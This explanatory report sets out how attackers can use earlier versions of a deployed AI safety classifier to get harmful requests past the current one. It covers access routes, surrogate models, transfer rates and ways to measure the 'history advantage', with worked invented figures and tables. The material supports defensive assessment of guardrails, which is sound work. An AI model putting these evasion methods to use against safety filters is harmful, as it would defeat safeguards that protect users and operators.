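# How much attackers can learn about a deployed AI classifier from its earlier versions

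## Deployed classifiers, their versions, and what outsiders can see of them

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, social networks use them to find hate speech, and companies that offer AI chatbots use them to block requests for help with weapons or hacking. Most of these classifiers have two categories, "allow" and "block". Companies replace their classifiers repeatedly, and outsiders can often get something from the earlier versions: the model itself, a way to send it inputs, a log of its past answers, or only the release notes for an update. Together, these make up the classifier's version history. The history might greatly help someone trying to get forbidden material past the current version, or it might be nearly worthless to them, depending on how much the versions have in common. An assessor can test how much it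 helps.

### From score to decision

Most classifiers of this kind work in two steps: they compute a number, then compare it with a limit. A toy spam filter is enough to show both. Suppose the filter has weights for five words: "winner" counts 2, "prize" and "claim" 1.5 each, "free" 1, and "meeting" −2. It adds up the weights of the words in a message, subtracts 3, and squeezes the result $z$ into the range from 0 to 1:

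$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights in "Winner! Claim your free prize" add up to 6, so $z = 3$ and the score is 0.95. "Free lunch after the meeting" has $z = -4$ and a score of 0.02. The threshold is the score at which the filter starts to block. With a threshold of 0.5, it blocks the first message and delivers the second. "Claim your free prize" scores 0.73, so the filter blocks it with a threshold of 0.5 but delivers it with a threshold of 0.9.

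The decision boundary separates the inputs a classifier allows from those it blocks. With the toy filter's threshold at 0.5, the boundary is where a message's weights add up to 3. Raising the threshold to 0.9 moves it to about 5.2, so an operator can move the boundary without retraining the classifier. An evasion is an input that the classifier should block but allows. For example, a prize scam written only in words for which the filter has no weights scores 0.05 and gets through. Nothing inside the filter identifies that message as a scam, so someone has to judge it against a policy. If the policy changes, the set of evasions changes too.

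Commercial classifiers replace the five weights with a neural network and keep the rest. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, and a yes-or-no verdict called "flagged". Developers can use the verdict or set their own limits on the scores. Sample code in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, for example, applies a separate limit of 0.5 to the violence score. Two services can therefore run the same model with different decision boundaries, so testing the model alone is not enough to determine what either service will let through.

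A chatbot can also refuse requests itself. Its developer trains it to do so, and the tendency to refuse sits in the same weights as everything else the model can do. A moderation classifier, often called a guardrail in the industry, is a separate, usually much smaller model that screens the chatbot's inputs and outputs. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the practical reason for having one: changing a large model's refusals requires expensive retraining, while a guardrail can be small enough to update and run beside the main model cheaply.

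It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a refusal came from the classifier or from the language model itself. When the biology classifier that runs alongside Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 fires, the system hands the request to a less capable model, and users can see the switch. A chatbot that just declines gives no such sign, so an assessor who compares refusals over time may be measuring the effects of the language model's training, the classifier, or both.

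### What the attacker has to work with

With white-box access, an attacker knows a model's weights and architecture and can calculate which changes to an input will lower its score. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reserves "white-box" for attackers who also know the training data and calls partial knowledge "gray-box". It also splits black-box attacks by whether the attacker sees scores or only decisions. In the toy filter, removing "free" from "Claim your free prize" lowers the score from 0.73 to 0.50, so an attacker who sees scores learns that the word counts, while one who sees only decisions gets "block" both times. Even so, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

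An attacker who cannot inspect the target can train a surrogate model, use white-box methods to find inputs that evade it, and try those inputs on the target. This often works, because models trained separately for the same task tend to have overlapping decision boundaries. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses "surrogate" more loosely, for any model whose parameters the attacker has and which the attacker uses to prepare inputs. An old version of the target would count under that definition, and it seems like an unusually good surrogate, since the same company built it for the same task, often from much of the same data.

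Real attackers do not always use elaborate methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers found 100 evasions among 4,600 webpages that a commercial phishing detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had used simple image edits and no optimisation.

### Why one version follows another

A developer may replace a classifier to counter new attacks or to detect new categories of harm. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports that OpenAI's current moderation model added categories that the old one could not detect.

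False alarms, by contrast, push companies to loosen their classifiers. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged a broad filter better than delaying the model for weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company updated the classifier in August. It rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, made new training data from them, and retrained the classifier. It then measured a fall of about 85% in biology requests diverted to the weaker model. The first version had deliberately blocked some very probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and the update unblocked much of that margin. Commercial pressure played some part in this round of changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company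 that routes requests between models, whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

Sometimes the policy a classifier enforces changes. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, in part because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to help users find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. That part of the improvement came from redefining what the classifier should block. Law and politics can also change policy. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) points to OpenAI's policy change in favour of "intellectual freedom" in February 2025, and to Chinese rules on what generated text must reflect.

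Anyone comparing versions of a classifier needs to know why it was updated. An update made to stop a new attack will normally block more, while one made to reduce false alarms allows more, and there is no particular reason to expect old evasions to stop working after it.

### Sangfor's guardrail, v0 to v6

Few companies describe their updates in enough detail for outsiders to follow one. One exception is Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company that put a 1.7-billion-parameter guardrail into production on 30 March 2026. Ming and colleagues trace six updates to it, v1 to v6, which an automated system carried out with little human help.

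A round begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm a gap, which is either a new attack technique or a harmful topic missing from the training data. A new technique wraps a familiar harmful request in an unfamiliar form, and staff collect these from customers, internal exercises, research papers and security forums. Requests on a missing topic use ordinary wording. Customers report most of these topics, as when a bank noticed requests for help with gambling getting through. To catch unreported topics, the system also measures how far each live conversation lies from its ten nearest neighbours in the training data. It sets aside conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data's own distances, groups similar ones, and passes a group to staff once it has 30 members. In either case, staff supply a description of the gap and at least 30 examples.

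Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half benign. Many of the benign examples closely resemble harmful ones, so the guardrail cannot tell them apart by topic or style alone. After checks on format, labels and coverage, the deployed guardrail classifies every example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or less. The system keeps all the hard examples and a sample of the easy ones. It keeps up to half as many easy examples as hard ones for the class (harmful or benign) that the guardrail already handles better, and up to a quarter as many for the other class.

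The sampling is lopsided because a classifier faced with something new tends to err in one direction. v0 caught only 43% of the gambling requests, whereas on role-play attacks it blocked 67% of the harmless messages. Hard examples therefore mostly have the same label, and training on them alone lowered Sangfor's F1 by 8 to 9 points. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses harmful inputs or blocks benign ones. The newest part of each training set consists largely of examples the previous version got wrong, so an outsider who knew that gambling was the topic and could query v3 on it would have a fair idea of what Sangfor had to correct in v4.

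The paper is inconsistent about where each version's training starts. Its overview says each version starts from the previous one, but the sections on training and experiments say every version starts from the same base model and is trained on all the data kept so far. The second account comes from the more detailed sections and is probably right. If so, v4 was trained on all of v3's training data but did not start from v3's fine-tuned weights.

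A new version goes live if it reaches an F1 of 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If its F1 is below 90, the system generates new data; if it is between 90 and 95, the system adds a stage of reinforcement learning. A normal round takes about 16 hours: 2 of staff time, 5 to write the examples, 3 to check and select them, and 6 to train. The extra stage, which v1 and v5 needed, brings the total to 24 hours. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. None of these figures includes the time before anyone notices the threat. Between April and June the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It left the other to the staff, an attack in a language with little training data.

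| Version | Threat behind the update | F1 on that threat, previous version | F1, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| v2 | Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| v3 | Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| v4 | Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| v5 | Role-play framing | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| v6 | Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 68.7 | 97.0 |

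For the classifier in the last row, v0 had an F1 score of 58.0 on requests disguised in mathematical symbols, and v5, after five updates aimed at other things, still scored only 68.7. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, so these scores do not show what share of old evasions kept working. They suggest that an update closes the gap it was made for but can leave others mostly open.

### How earlier versions become visible

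Attackers can learn the most from classifiers with open weights. Sangfor's comparison covered several guardrails that anyone can download, including Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The publisher cannot recall a downloaded copy when it releases a successor, so whoever has one keeps white-box access to that version permanently and can query it without limit or supervision.

Dated API snapshots reveal less, but they can do so for two versions at once. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model that someone can run or query. OpenAI's *text-moderation* says developers can lock in a version so that its behaviour stays the same. OpenAI released omni-moderation-2024-09-26 on 26 September 2024, and its *Deprecations* records that the predecessor, text-moderation-007, ran until 27 October 2025. For 13 months, a developer could send the same text to both and compare the scores. Fu, Hong and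 Deng (2026) argue in *Timing is Everything* that attackers can realistically expect this sort of access, since commercial platforms such as DataRobot and H2O MLOps also keep several versions of a model available. The access is black-box and ends when the company shuts down the old snapshot.

Software on users' devices can include the classifier, as Google's Chrome browser did with its phishing filter. SecuRing's *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* explains that a developer who packs a model inside an iPhone app has to update the app to update the model, so anyone who keeps old app files also has the old models. An outsider can extract an unencrypted model file and have white-box access, though encryption makes this harder. Sometimes only part of the system leaks. Willison (2024), in *6th August 2024*, reproduced instructions found in a test version of Apple's macOS that appear to belong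 to a safety filter for image requests, including its list of forbidden categories. An attacker can learn from such a list what the filter is meant to block, but little about where its boundary lies.

An attacker who steals a classifier's weights gets the same white-box access as if the company had released them openly. But after a theft, the company may not know whether any versions were stolen, or which ones.

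Recorded outputs can be enough to build a surrogate, or copy, of a classifier. Proofpoint, an email security company, used to write its spam scores into message headers, and researchers collected enough of them to train a copy of the scoring model and use it against the real product. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a demonstration that led to no attacks in the wild. Proofpoint answered in its *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020) that it updates its spam rules every five minutes, that most customers also use a newer engine which adjusts in real time for each recipient, and that the copied score was only an intermediate one. The first point assumes that frequent updates make a copy useless, but Proofpoint gave no measurements of how quickly a copy becomes outdated.

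Outsiders can also record a classifier's behavior over time themselves. Dai and colleagues sent Wikipedia text on 421 social topics to OpenAI's moderation endpoint and three chatbots every two weeks. They found changes that no company had announced, such as a marked rise in August 2025 in GPT-4.1's refusals of material about Israel. Such a log covers only the inputs that were sent, and scores from different dates may not be comparable. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), Pozzobon (2023) found that scores from Perspective API, which rates the toxicity of text, varied significantly between evaluation periods. OpenAI wrote in *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* that it designed its newer moderation scores so that old thresholds should work much the same on future models, but it warns in its current guide that policies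 built on the scores may need recalibrating.

Release notes give attackers only hints about where to look, since they contain neither the model nor its outputs. Lakera, which sells filters for AI systems, told customers that an update had reduced false positives "especially in weapons category" and had taken common phrases off a whitelist. An attacker can infer that the filter now probably allows more text about weapons. Performance figures can also provide hints. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports how well the model's scores separate harmful text from the rest, with results of 0.950 out of 1 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. These results also depend on how common each category is in the test data, so the gap is only a rough guide to where the model is weak.

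How useful any of this is to an attacker depends on three questions. Do inputs that got past the old versions still get past the new one? Does the difference between two versions reveal what the update changed, and therefore which attacks or topics the company had just noticed? Can someone who has followed several versions predict the next one well enough to prepare evasions before it goes live?

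## Defining the attacker and measuring what a version history adds

How much a version history helps an attacker depends on what else the attacker has. Four old versions might matter a great deal to someone who can send the current classifier only ten inputs, and hardly at all to someone who can send it a million. An assessor therefore has to write down what the attacker has before running any test, and then compare that attacker with one who has the same resources but no old versions.

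### Specifying the attacker

Defining the attacker starts with listing the old versions and the attacker's access to each. An outsider might have the weights of v1, some recorded scores from v2, and only the release notes for v3. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) assumes the worst case, in which someone steals every version in turn, the owner notices each theft and deploys a replacement, and the attacker has white-box access to every version except the one now running. This much access is realistic for a guardrail whose publisher has released the weights of all its earlier versions, but it greatly overstates what most outsiders have for a moderation service that has only ever run behind an API.

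The definition of the attacker should describe access to the current version in the same detail. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorts 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by their assumptions. These include whether the attacker can query the target before making a final attempt, and whether each reply contains only a label, the scores of the top few categories, or every score. When the only categories are "allow" and "block", the attacker sees either scores or just the decision. Seeing scores can make an attack much more likely to succeed. When an attack had to produce one particular wrong label within 10,000 queries, the best method that used only labels succeeded about 20% of the time, while methods that used every score almost always succeeded.

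The amount of data the attacker has matters, as does how closely it resembles the target's training data. Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for someone with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although they think this is the most realistic case. In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) assume a stronger attacker, who has 10% of the original training data.

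The assessor should limit the attacker's computing power by setting a time limit. Many attacks improve an input in small steps, and studies usually give each attack the same number of steps. When Suya and colleagues ran attacks for longer, the success rate of one rose from under 20% at the usual 40 steps to nearly 80%, and it still took less time than a slower attack needed for 40 steps. In tests of version histories, an attack that uses four old models at every step takes roughly four times as long per step as an attack that uses one, so equal steps would give the attacker with the history extra computing power.

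*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the true criterion for a successful attack from the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt met it. An attack on a classifier succeeds if content prohibited by the current policy gets past it. A judge has to check that the content is still harmful, because an attacker can get almost anything past a filter by changing it until it is no longer harmful.

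Here is a complete specification for an invented test, which the rest of this section uses as its example.

| Item | Invented test |
|---|---|
| Old versions | v1 to v4 of a text classifier; v5 is now running |
| Access to old versions | Weights of all four |
| Access to v5 | 500 queries per request; replies say only "allow" or "block" |
| Data | 20,000 labelled public examples, none from the company |
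| Other models | Any guardrail that is free to download |
| Computing power | One GPU, for 24 hours of preparation and 10 minutes per request |
| Test set | 500 requests that v5's policy forbids and that v5 blocks when unaltered |
| Success | Within 500 queries, v5 allows a reworded request that two reviewers agree still breaks the policy |

### History advantage

History advantage is the attacker's success with the version history minus the success of the same attacker without it:

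$$\text{history advantage} = P(\text{success with history}) - P(\text{success without history})$$

The attacker with access to earlier versions and the baseline attacker without it have the same queries, data, computing power and test set. Both can also train surrogate models. The comparison is most likely to go wrong if the baseline leaves out surrogates, because it would then attribute their benefit to the version history.

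Suppose that in the invented test an attacker who uses only queries succeeds on 60 of the 500 requests, or 12%. Training surrogates as well raises this to 100, or 20%, and adding the four old versions raises it to 145, or 29%. The history therefore adds 9 points. The other 8 points of the 17-point gain over queries alone come from surrogates, which anyone with public data can train. The attacker would still have reached 20% if the company had kept its old versions secret.

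Suya and colleagues show how misleading a weak baseline can be. A published attack that used four surrogate models needed an average of 1,242 queries per image, against 2,317 for an older attack without surrogates, so the newer attack looked nearly twice as efficient. When they gave the older attack the same four surrogates, its average fell to 117 queries. They did this in the simplest way they could think of, by having the attack first try inputs that fooled the surrogates and search with further queries only when those failed.

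Privacy research has already compared attackers with and without access to earlier versions of a model. Membership inference attacks work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (2022) compares an attacker who sees a model before and after an update with one who sees only the updated model. The second attacker uses whichever of three existing attacks works best in each setting. The attacker who saw both versions did better on every dataset and for every size of update. An assessor of classifiers should likewise use the best attack available without the history as the baseline, even if it is a different kind of attack from the one that uses the history.

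The 9 points are what the history adds for an attacker who already has surrogates. An attacker without surrogates would probably gain more from the same four versions, because surrogates and old versions provide much of the same information. If that attacker reached 26% in the invented test using only queries and old versions, the history would add 14 points. The 9-point figure is normally the relevant one for a company deciding whether to withhold old versions, because withholding them does not take away anyone's surrogates.

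An attacker can always ignore the old versions, so having them should never hurt. If a test finds a clearly negative advantage, the attacker probably used the history poorly, for example by spending most of the 10 minutes on an old version that had little in common with v5.

Small tests give very uncertain estimates. Suppose 65 of the 500 requests succeed only with the history and 20 succeed only without it, which gives the net gain of 45. A 95% confidence interval for the advantage then runs from about 5.5 to 12.5 points. With 100 requests and the same proportions, it runs from about 1 to 17 points, and the assessor could conclude little more than that the history seems to help. The calculation requires each request's outcome under both attackers, so the assessor should record those outcomes as well as the two totals.

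### Queries saved

Another measure of the gain is the number of queries the history saves at the same success rate. Suppose the attacker without the history needs all 500 queries per request to reach 20%, while the attacker with it needs 150. The history then saves 350 queries per request, or 70%. Queries to the old versions do not count, because the attacker has their weights.

Some queries cost more than others. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that an input the classifier blocks can lead to a suspended account, while an input it allows costs almost nothing. They write the attacker's cost as

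$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \, c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ counts those the classifier blocks, $c_0$ is the small cost of any query, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of a blocked one. In the existing attacks they tested, the classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries. Suppose that in the invented test it blocks 300 of the 500 queries without the history and 60 of the 150 with it, and that the company suspends an account after 100 blocked inputs. The attacker then goes through three accounts per request without the history and does not lose even one with it. The true costs are hard to estimate and differ between services, so Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts and letting readers put in their own prices.

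Measuring queries saved is most useful when attackers nearly always succeed eventually, with or without the version history. In the experiment by Suya and colleagues, the older attack reached 100% success with and without surrogates, but using surrogates reduced the number of queries by 95%. The measure is useless for an attacker who cannot query the current version. It can also mislead if the assessor averages only over successful attempts, because an attacker with the history may succeed on harder requests that take many queries, which raises the average even though the attacker is doing better.

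### Transfer rates

Many studies report no history advantage, only a transfer rate: the share of evasions that worked on one or more source models and also work on the target. Ding and colleagues define two kinds for version histories. They start from the attackable region of a version, which is the set of all its evasions. Call this $A_1$ for the first version $M_1$, $A_2$ for the second, and so on. Directional transfer from one old version to a new one is

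$$T(M_1 \to M_2) = \frac{\text{area}(A_1 \cap A_2)}{\text{area}(A_1)}$$

The top is the region where both versions fail, and the bottom is the region where the old one fails. Compound transfer, from all the old versions together to version $i$, is

$$T(\{M_1,\dots,M_{i-1}\} \to M_i) = \frac{\text{area}\big(A_i \cap (A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_{i-1})\big)}{\text{area}(A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_{i-1})}$$

The denominator is the area where at least one old version fails, and the numerator is the part of that area where the new version also fails. The formulas use areas because Ding and colleagues wrote them for a toy classifier that divides points on a plane with a straight line. Nobody can measure such areas for a real classifier, so in their experiments they make 1,000 evasions that work on at least one old version, submit them to the new one, and report the share that succeed. They also consider a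 "cautious" attacker who submits only evasions that worked on every old version.

Both formulas give conditional rates. They start from inputs that already beat an old version and leave open how many such inputs there are. Take two invented classifiers, each tested on 1,000 forbidden inputs:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that evade the old version | 40 | 400 |
| Of these, inputs that also evade the new version | 30 | 100 |
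| Directional transfer rate | 75% | 25% |
| Share of all 1,000 inputs | 3% | 10% |

A has three times B's transfer rate, but B lets through more than three times as many of the old evasions. The transfer rate also depends on direction. If A's new version allows 60 of the 1,000 inputs, the old version also allows 30 of those 60, so the rate from new to old is 50%.

Compound transfer can even fall while the attacker gains working evasions. Suppose classifier A had another old version that allowed 200 more inputs, 40 of which also get past the new version. The attacker would then have 70 working evasions instead of 30, but the compound rate would fall from 75% to 29% (70 out of 240). An assessor who reports a transfer rate should therefore also report how many inputs the attacker started with and how many got past an old version.

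The experiments also differ from the formula. The formula weights every evasion equally, but a competent attacker looks for inputs that fool all the old versions at once, since those are the most likely to fool the next one. About 90% of the compound evasions that Ding and colleagues made fooled every earlier version. The measured rate therefore describes one attack, and it may well be higher than the ratio of areas.

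Most importantly, a transfer rate alone doesn't measure how much the version history adds, because it has no baseline. If 60% of the evasions made on v4 work on v5, but 55% of those made on a surrogate also work and are just as easy to make, the history adds very little.

### Number of breaches recoverable

Shan and colleagues' "number of breaches recoverable" measures how long an owner can keep replacing stolen models. It counts the thefts after which the owner can still deploy a version that resists attacks built from all the stolen ones. A value of 0 means that attacks built from one stolen version defeat every replacement. Published values are often fractions because they are averages over several runs.

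The number depends on the attack success rate the owner accepts. Shan and colleagues count a model as recovered if attacks from the stolen versions succeed at most 20% of the time, though owners can choose another limit. One reason they give for 20% is that classifiers often misclassify close to that share of ordinary inputs anyway. That is true of one of the two tasks they name, but their own model misclassifies only about 8% of inputs on the other. They also argue that at 20% an attacker needs five attempts on average. That is not much protection for a content filter. If attempts are independent, at least one of five succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%.

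The number of breaches a defence can recover from also depends on how many false alarms it is allowed. The defence by Shan and colleagues includes a filter that rejects suspicious inputs, and a stricter filter stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless inputs. The same system could recover from about 4 breaches with no false alarms and about 7 with a false-alarm rate of 4%. That rate might be too high for a moderation service that handles mostly harmless messages, so the number of breaches means little without the false-alarm rate.

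The measure also does not isolate what the version history adds. If attackers with surrogates alone beat a classifier 25% of the time, and old versions work no better than surrogates, the number of breaches recoverable and the history advantage are both 0. The company has a weak classifier, and keeping its old versions secret would not help.

### Unequal attempts and changed denominators

Much of the evidence on measurement errors comes from research on jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported 89% success for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The older attack got one response per request. The new one got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. If a single response has a success probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent responses succeeds with probability

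$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

so a request that works 1% of the time works 98% of the time when the attacker can pick from 392 responses.

Sending the same text to a classifier again usually gives the same answer, so repetition alone rarely helps an attacker. Different rewordings give the attacker new chances to succeed, and an attacker with four old versions can easily prepare four rewordings of each request, one against each version. If each has an independent 10% chance of passing v5, the attacker succeeds 34% of the time, while a baseline attacker who submits one equally good rewording succeeds 10% of the time. The difference comes entirely from the three extra attempts. An assessor can detect this by plotting success against the number of attempts for both attackers. If the curves coincide, the history has added nothing.

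Updates can also change which inputs count as evasions. When Anthropic began to let Claude help users find software vulnerabilities, old inputs that had got such requests past the classifier stopped being evasions. An assessor who keeps them in the test set will find that nearly all of them still get past the classifier. This error produces a very high transfer rate only on the topics that the company has just unblocked.

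Some test sets contain requests that are harmless even before an attacker alters them. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities in a published test set. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one request, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. Including harmless requests produces a high success rate even without an attack, so the invented test includes only requests that v5 blocks when unaltered.

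### Unreliable judges

Large tests produce more outputs than people can read, so researchers usually let a language model judge which attempts succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 chatbot responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful, drawn from four models under five kinds of attack. By the paper's counts, people agreed that 1,437 (22%) were harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that count and 22% beside the harmless one, but its other figures fit the counts.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average these did only slightly better than chance.

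Attacks that make many attempts benefit most when a judge mistakes failures for successes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts will credit an attacker with success on 39.5% of requests after 50 independent attempts at each, even if every attempt fails.

Using the same judge for both attackers does not solve the problem. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, a judge who recognises a share TPR of true successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of failures will on average report

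$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail 50% of the time and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. The same could easily happen with a version history. Text optimised against four old models may be more garbled than text from the baseline attack, and a judge may be worse at noticing that its harmful meaning has gone.

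An assessor who knows the two error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a cheaper automated judge had replaced the reviewers in the invented test and produced the same success rates of 20% and 29%. Suppose also that it recognises 90% of true successes for both attackers, but wrongly accepts 5% of failures by the attacker without the history and 10% by the attacker with it. The true success rates would be about 18% and 24%, so the history would add about 6 percentage points instead of 9. People must label a random sample of both successes and failures for each attacker to estimate the judge's error rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the success rate by the share of claimed successes that people confirm. This ignores successes that the judge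 missed, so it can underestimate the true rate.

The usual sign of a bad judge is that the result changes when a different judge is used. Another sign is that the measured advantage keeps growing with the number of attempts while people confirm a smaller and smaller share of the successes.

### Attacks that ignore the defence

A defence often looks strong because it was tested against attacks written before it existed. Shan and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers broke 13 published defences, each with an attack adapted to it. The same problem affects tests of their own system, which filters out inputs that fit an old version suspiciously well. Standard attacks that optimise harder produce inputs that fit the old versions even better, so the filter catches more of them and the system appears to do best against the strongest attackers.

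That pattern is a warning sign in any evaluation. An attacker with more time or a larger budget can always do what a weaker one does, so if success falls as resources rise, the attack is pursuing the wrong goal. Shan and colleagues therefore tried seven adapted attacks, which reduced the number of breaches the defender could recover from by up to about 1.7. They expect that someone could design better ones.

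An assessor who only replays old evasions against v5, without adapting them to what v5 does differently, will underestimate the history advantage. An assessor who spends weeks tuning the attack that uses the history, but uses an existing baseline attack without tuning it, will overestimate the advantage. The assessor should put about the same amount of work into both attacks and record how much each one got.

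### Success rates from different studies

A baseline taken from a published paper is not a reliable comparison for a new measurement of the attacker with the history, because the measured success rate can depend heavily on how responses are scored. In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreaks on three open-weight models with the same 50 requests and scored the results in three ways. One attack, which translated the requests into languages with little training data, succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a check for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that followed a detailed scoring guide. It ranked first of the eight by the first two methods and last by the third. When the researchers read the final responses from one of the models, they found that 31 of the 50 had merely translated the request back into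 English, without refusing or providing any help.

The number of attempts mattered almost as much. Under the original settings, one attack led another by 64% to 32%. When both were limited to five responses per request, the first attack trailed by 16% to 66%. The limit also cut the first attack from five separate searches to one, so we can't tell how much of the reversal came from the number of responses alone. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment or check their language-model judge against independent labels, so its 2.7% may not be the true figure. The disagreement is still far larger than the 9-point advantage in the invented test, and larger than most advantages from version history are likely to be.

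Readers can tell that two studies are incompatible when they report very different success rates for the same attack on the same model. Often the studies don't share an attack and a model, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers do not define their success rates clearly enough for a reader to tell what was counted. An assessor therefore has to run both attackers in the same test, with the same requests, judge and budget. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping every attempt in order, along with the judge's version and instructions, so that others can later recount the results under a different definition of success.

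## Testing whether evasions of old versions still work on new ones

The simplest way for an attacker to use an old version is to find inputs that evade it and send the same inputs to the current one. The attacker can do the slow search on a downloaded copy of the old version and then needs only one query to the current version per attempt. An assessor can measure how often this works by trying it for every pair of versions.

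### The source-by-target table

The assessor starts with one list of forbidden requests and runs the same attack, with the same budget, against each version in turn. Reviewers throw out anything that does not break the current policy. The assessor then submits the remaining evasions, without changing a character, to every later version at the threshold the company used for it. The results go into a table with a row for each source version and a column for each target. These are invented results for five versions of a classifier, with an extra row for evasions made on a surrogate model:

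| Made on | Evasions | Work on v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 200 | 100% | 60% | 45% | 10% | 35% |
| v2 | 200 | | 100% | 70% | 15% | 40% |
| v3 | 200 | | | 100% | 20% | 45% |
| v4 | 50 | | | | 100% | 30% |
| Surrogate | 200 | 40% | 35% | 30% | 8% | 25% |

Each row shows how long evasions keep working. Those made on v1 gradually become less effective until v4, which blocks 90% of them. Each column shows which source version is most useful against one target. Against v5, evasions made on v3 have the highest success rate, at 45%. The 30% rate for evasions made on v4 is based on only 50 attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to 43%, so v3 is probably the better source, but the test is too small to confirm it.

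The table also shows that some old evasions work again on v5. Of the 200 made on v1, 20 work on v4 and 70 on v5, so at least 50 that v4 blocked now get through. The number is higher if some of the 20 that worked on v4 fail on v5, and the assessor can find it only by keeping the result for each input. A company that tested each release only against evasions of the previous one would see rates of 60%, 70%, 20% and 30%. It would not learn that 90 of the inputs made on v3 work on v5. Evasions are especially likely to return when a company loosens a classifier to reduce false alarms.

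The surrogate row is the baseline. In this example, 25% of the evasions found on the surrogate work on v5, compared with 45% of those found on v3, so v3 is the better source. The 20-point gap is only the difference in transfer rates, not the history advantage.

### Why evasions carry over

The toy spam filter blocks a message when its word weights add up to more than 3. "Claim your free prize" adds up to 4. Adding the word "meeting", which has a weight of −2, lowers the total to 2, so the message gets through. If an update raises the weight of "winner" from 2 to 3, the evasion still works because the message does not contain that word. If the update instead changes the weight of "meeting" from −2 to −0.5, the total is 3.5 and the filter blocks the message.

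An evasion therefore still works after an update that doesn't change what it exploits, and most updates leave much of the classifier unchanged. A company usually keeps most of its training data, as Sangfor does, and often the same base model. Versions trained this way tend to learn the same features, meaning the patterns they treat as evidence for or against blocking, so a misleading feature causes errors in all of them.

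A neural network has no fixed weight for each word. Its gradient plays a similar role, because it gives the rate at which the score $z$ changes as each part of the input changes. An attacker who has only the old version moves the input a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the old score fastest. The new version's score then falls by about

$$\varepsilon \,\lVert g_{\text{new}}\rVert \cos\theta$$

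where $g_{\text{new}}$ is the new version's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two versions' gradients. If the gradients point the same way, the attacker does as well as with the new version itself. If they are at right angles, the change does nothing.

The formula also suggests that stronger evasions are more likely to keep working on new versions. If an input scores 1 unit above the boundary in both versions and the two gradients are equally long, an evasion that lowers the old score by 1.5 gets past the new version only if $\cos\theta$ is above 0.67. For an evasion that lowers it by 3, the threshold is 0.33. The approximation holds for small changes to continuous inputs such as images. Replacing a word is a discrete change, so the formula is only a rough guide for text.

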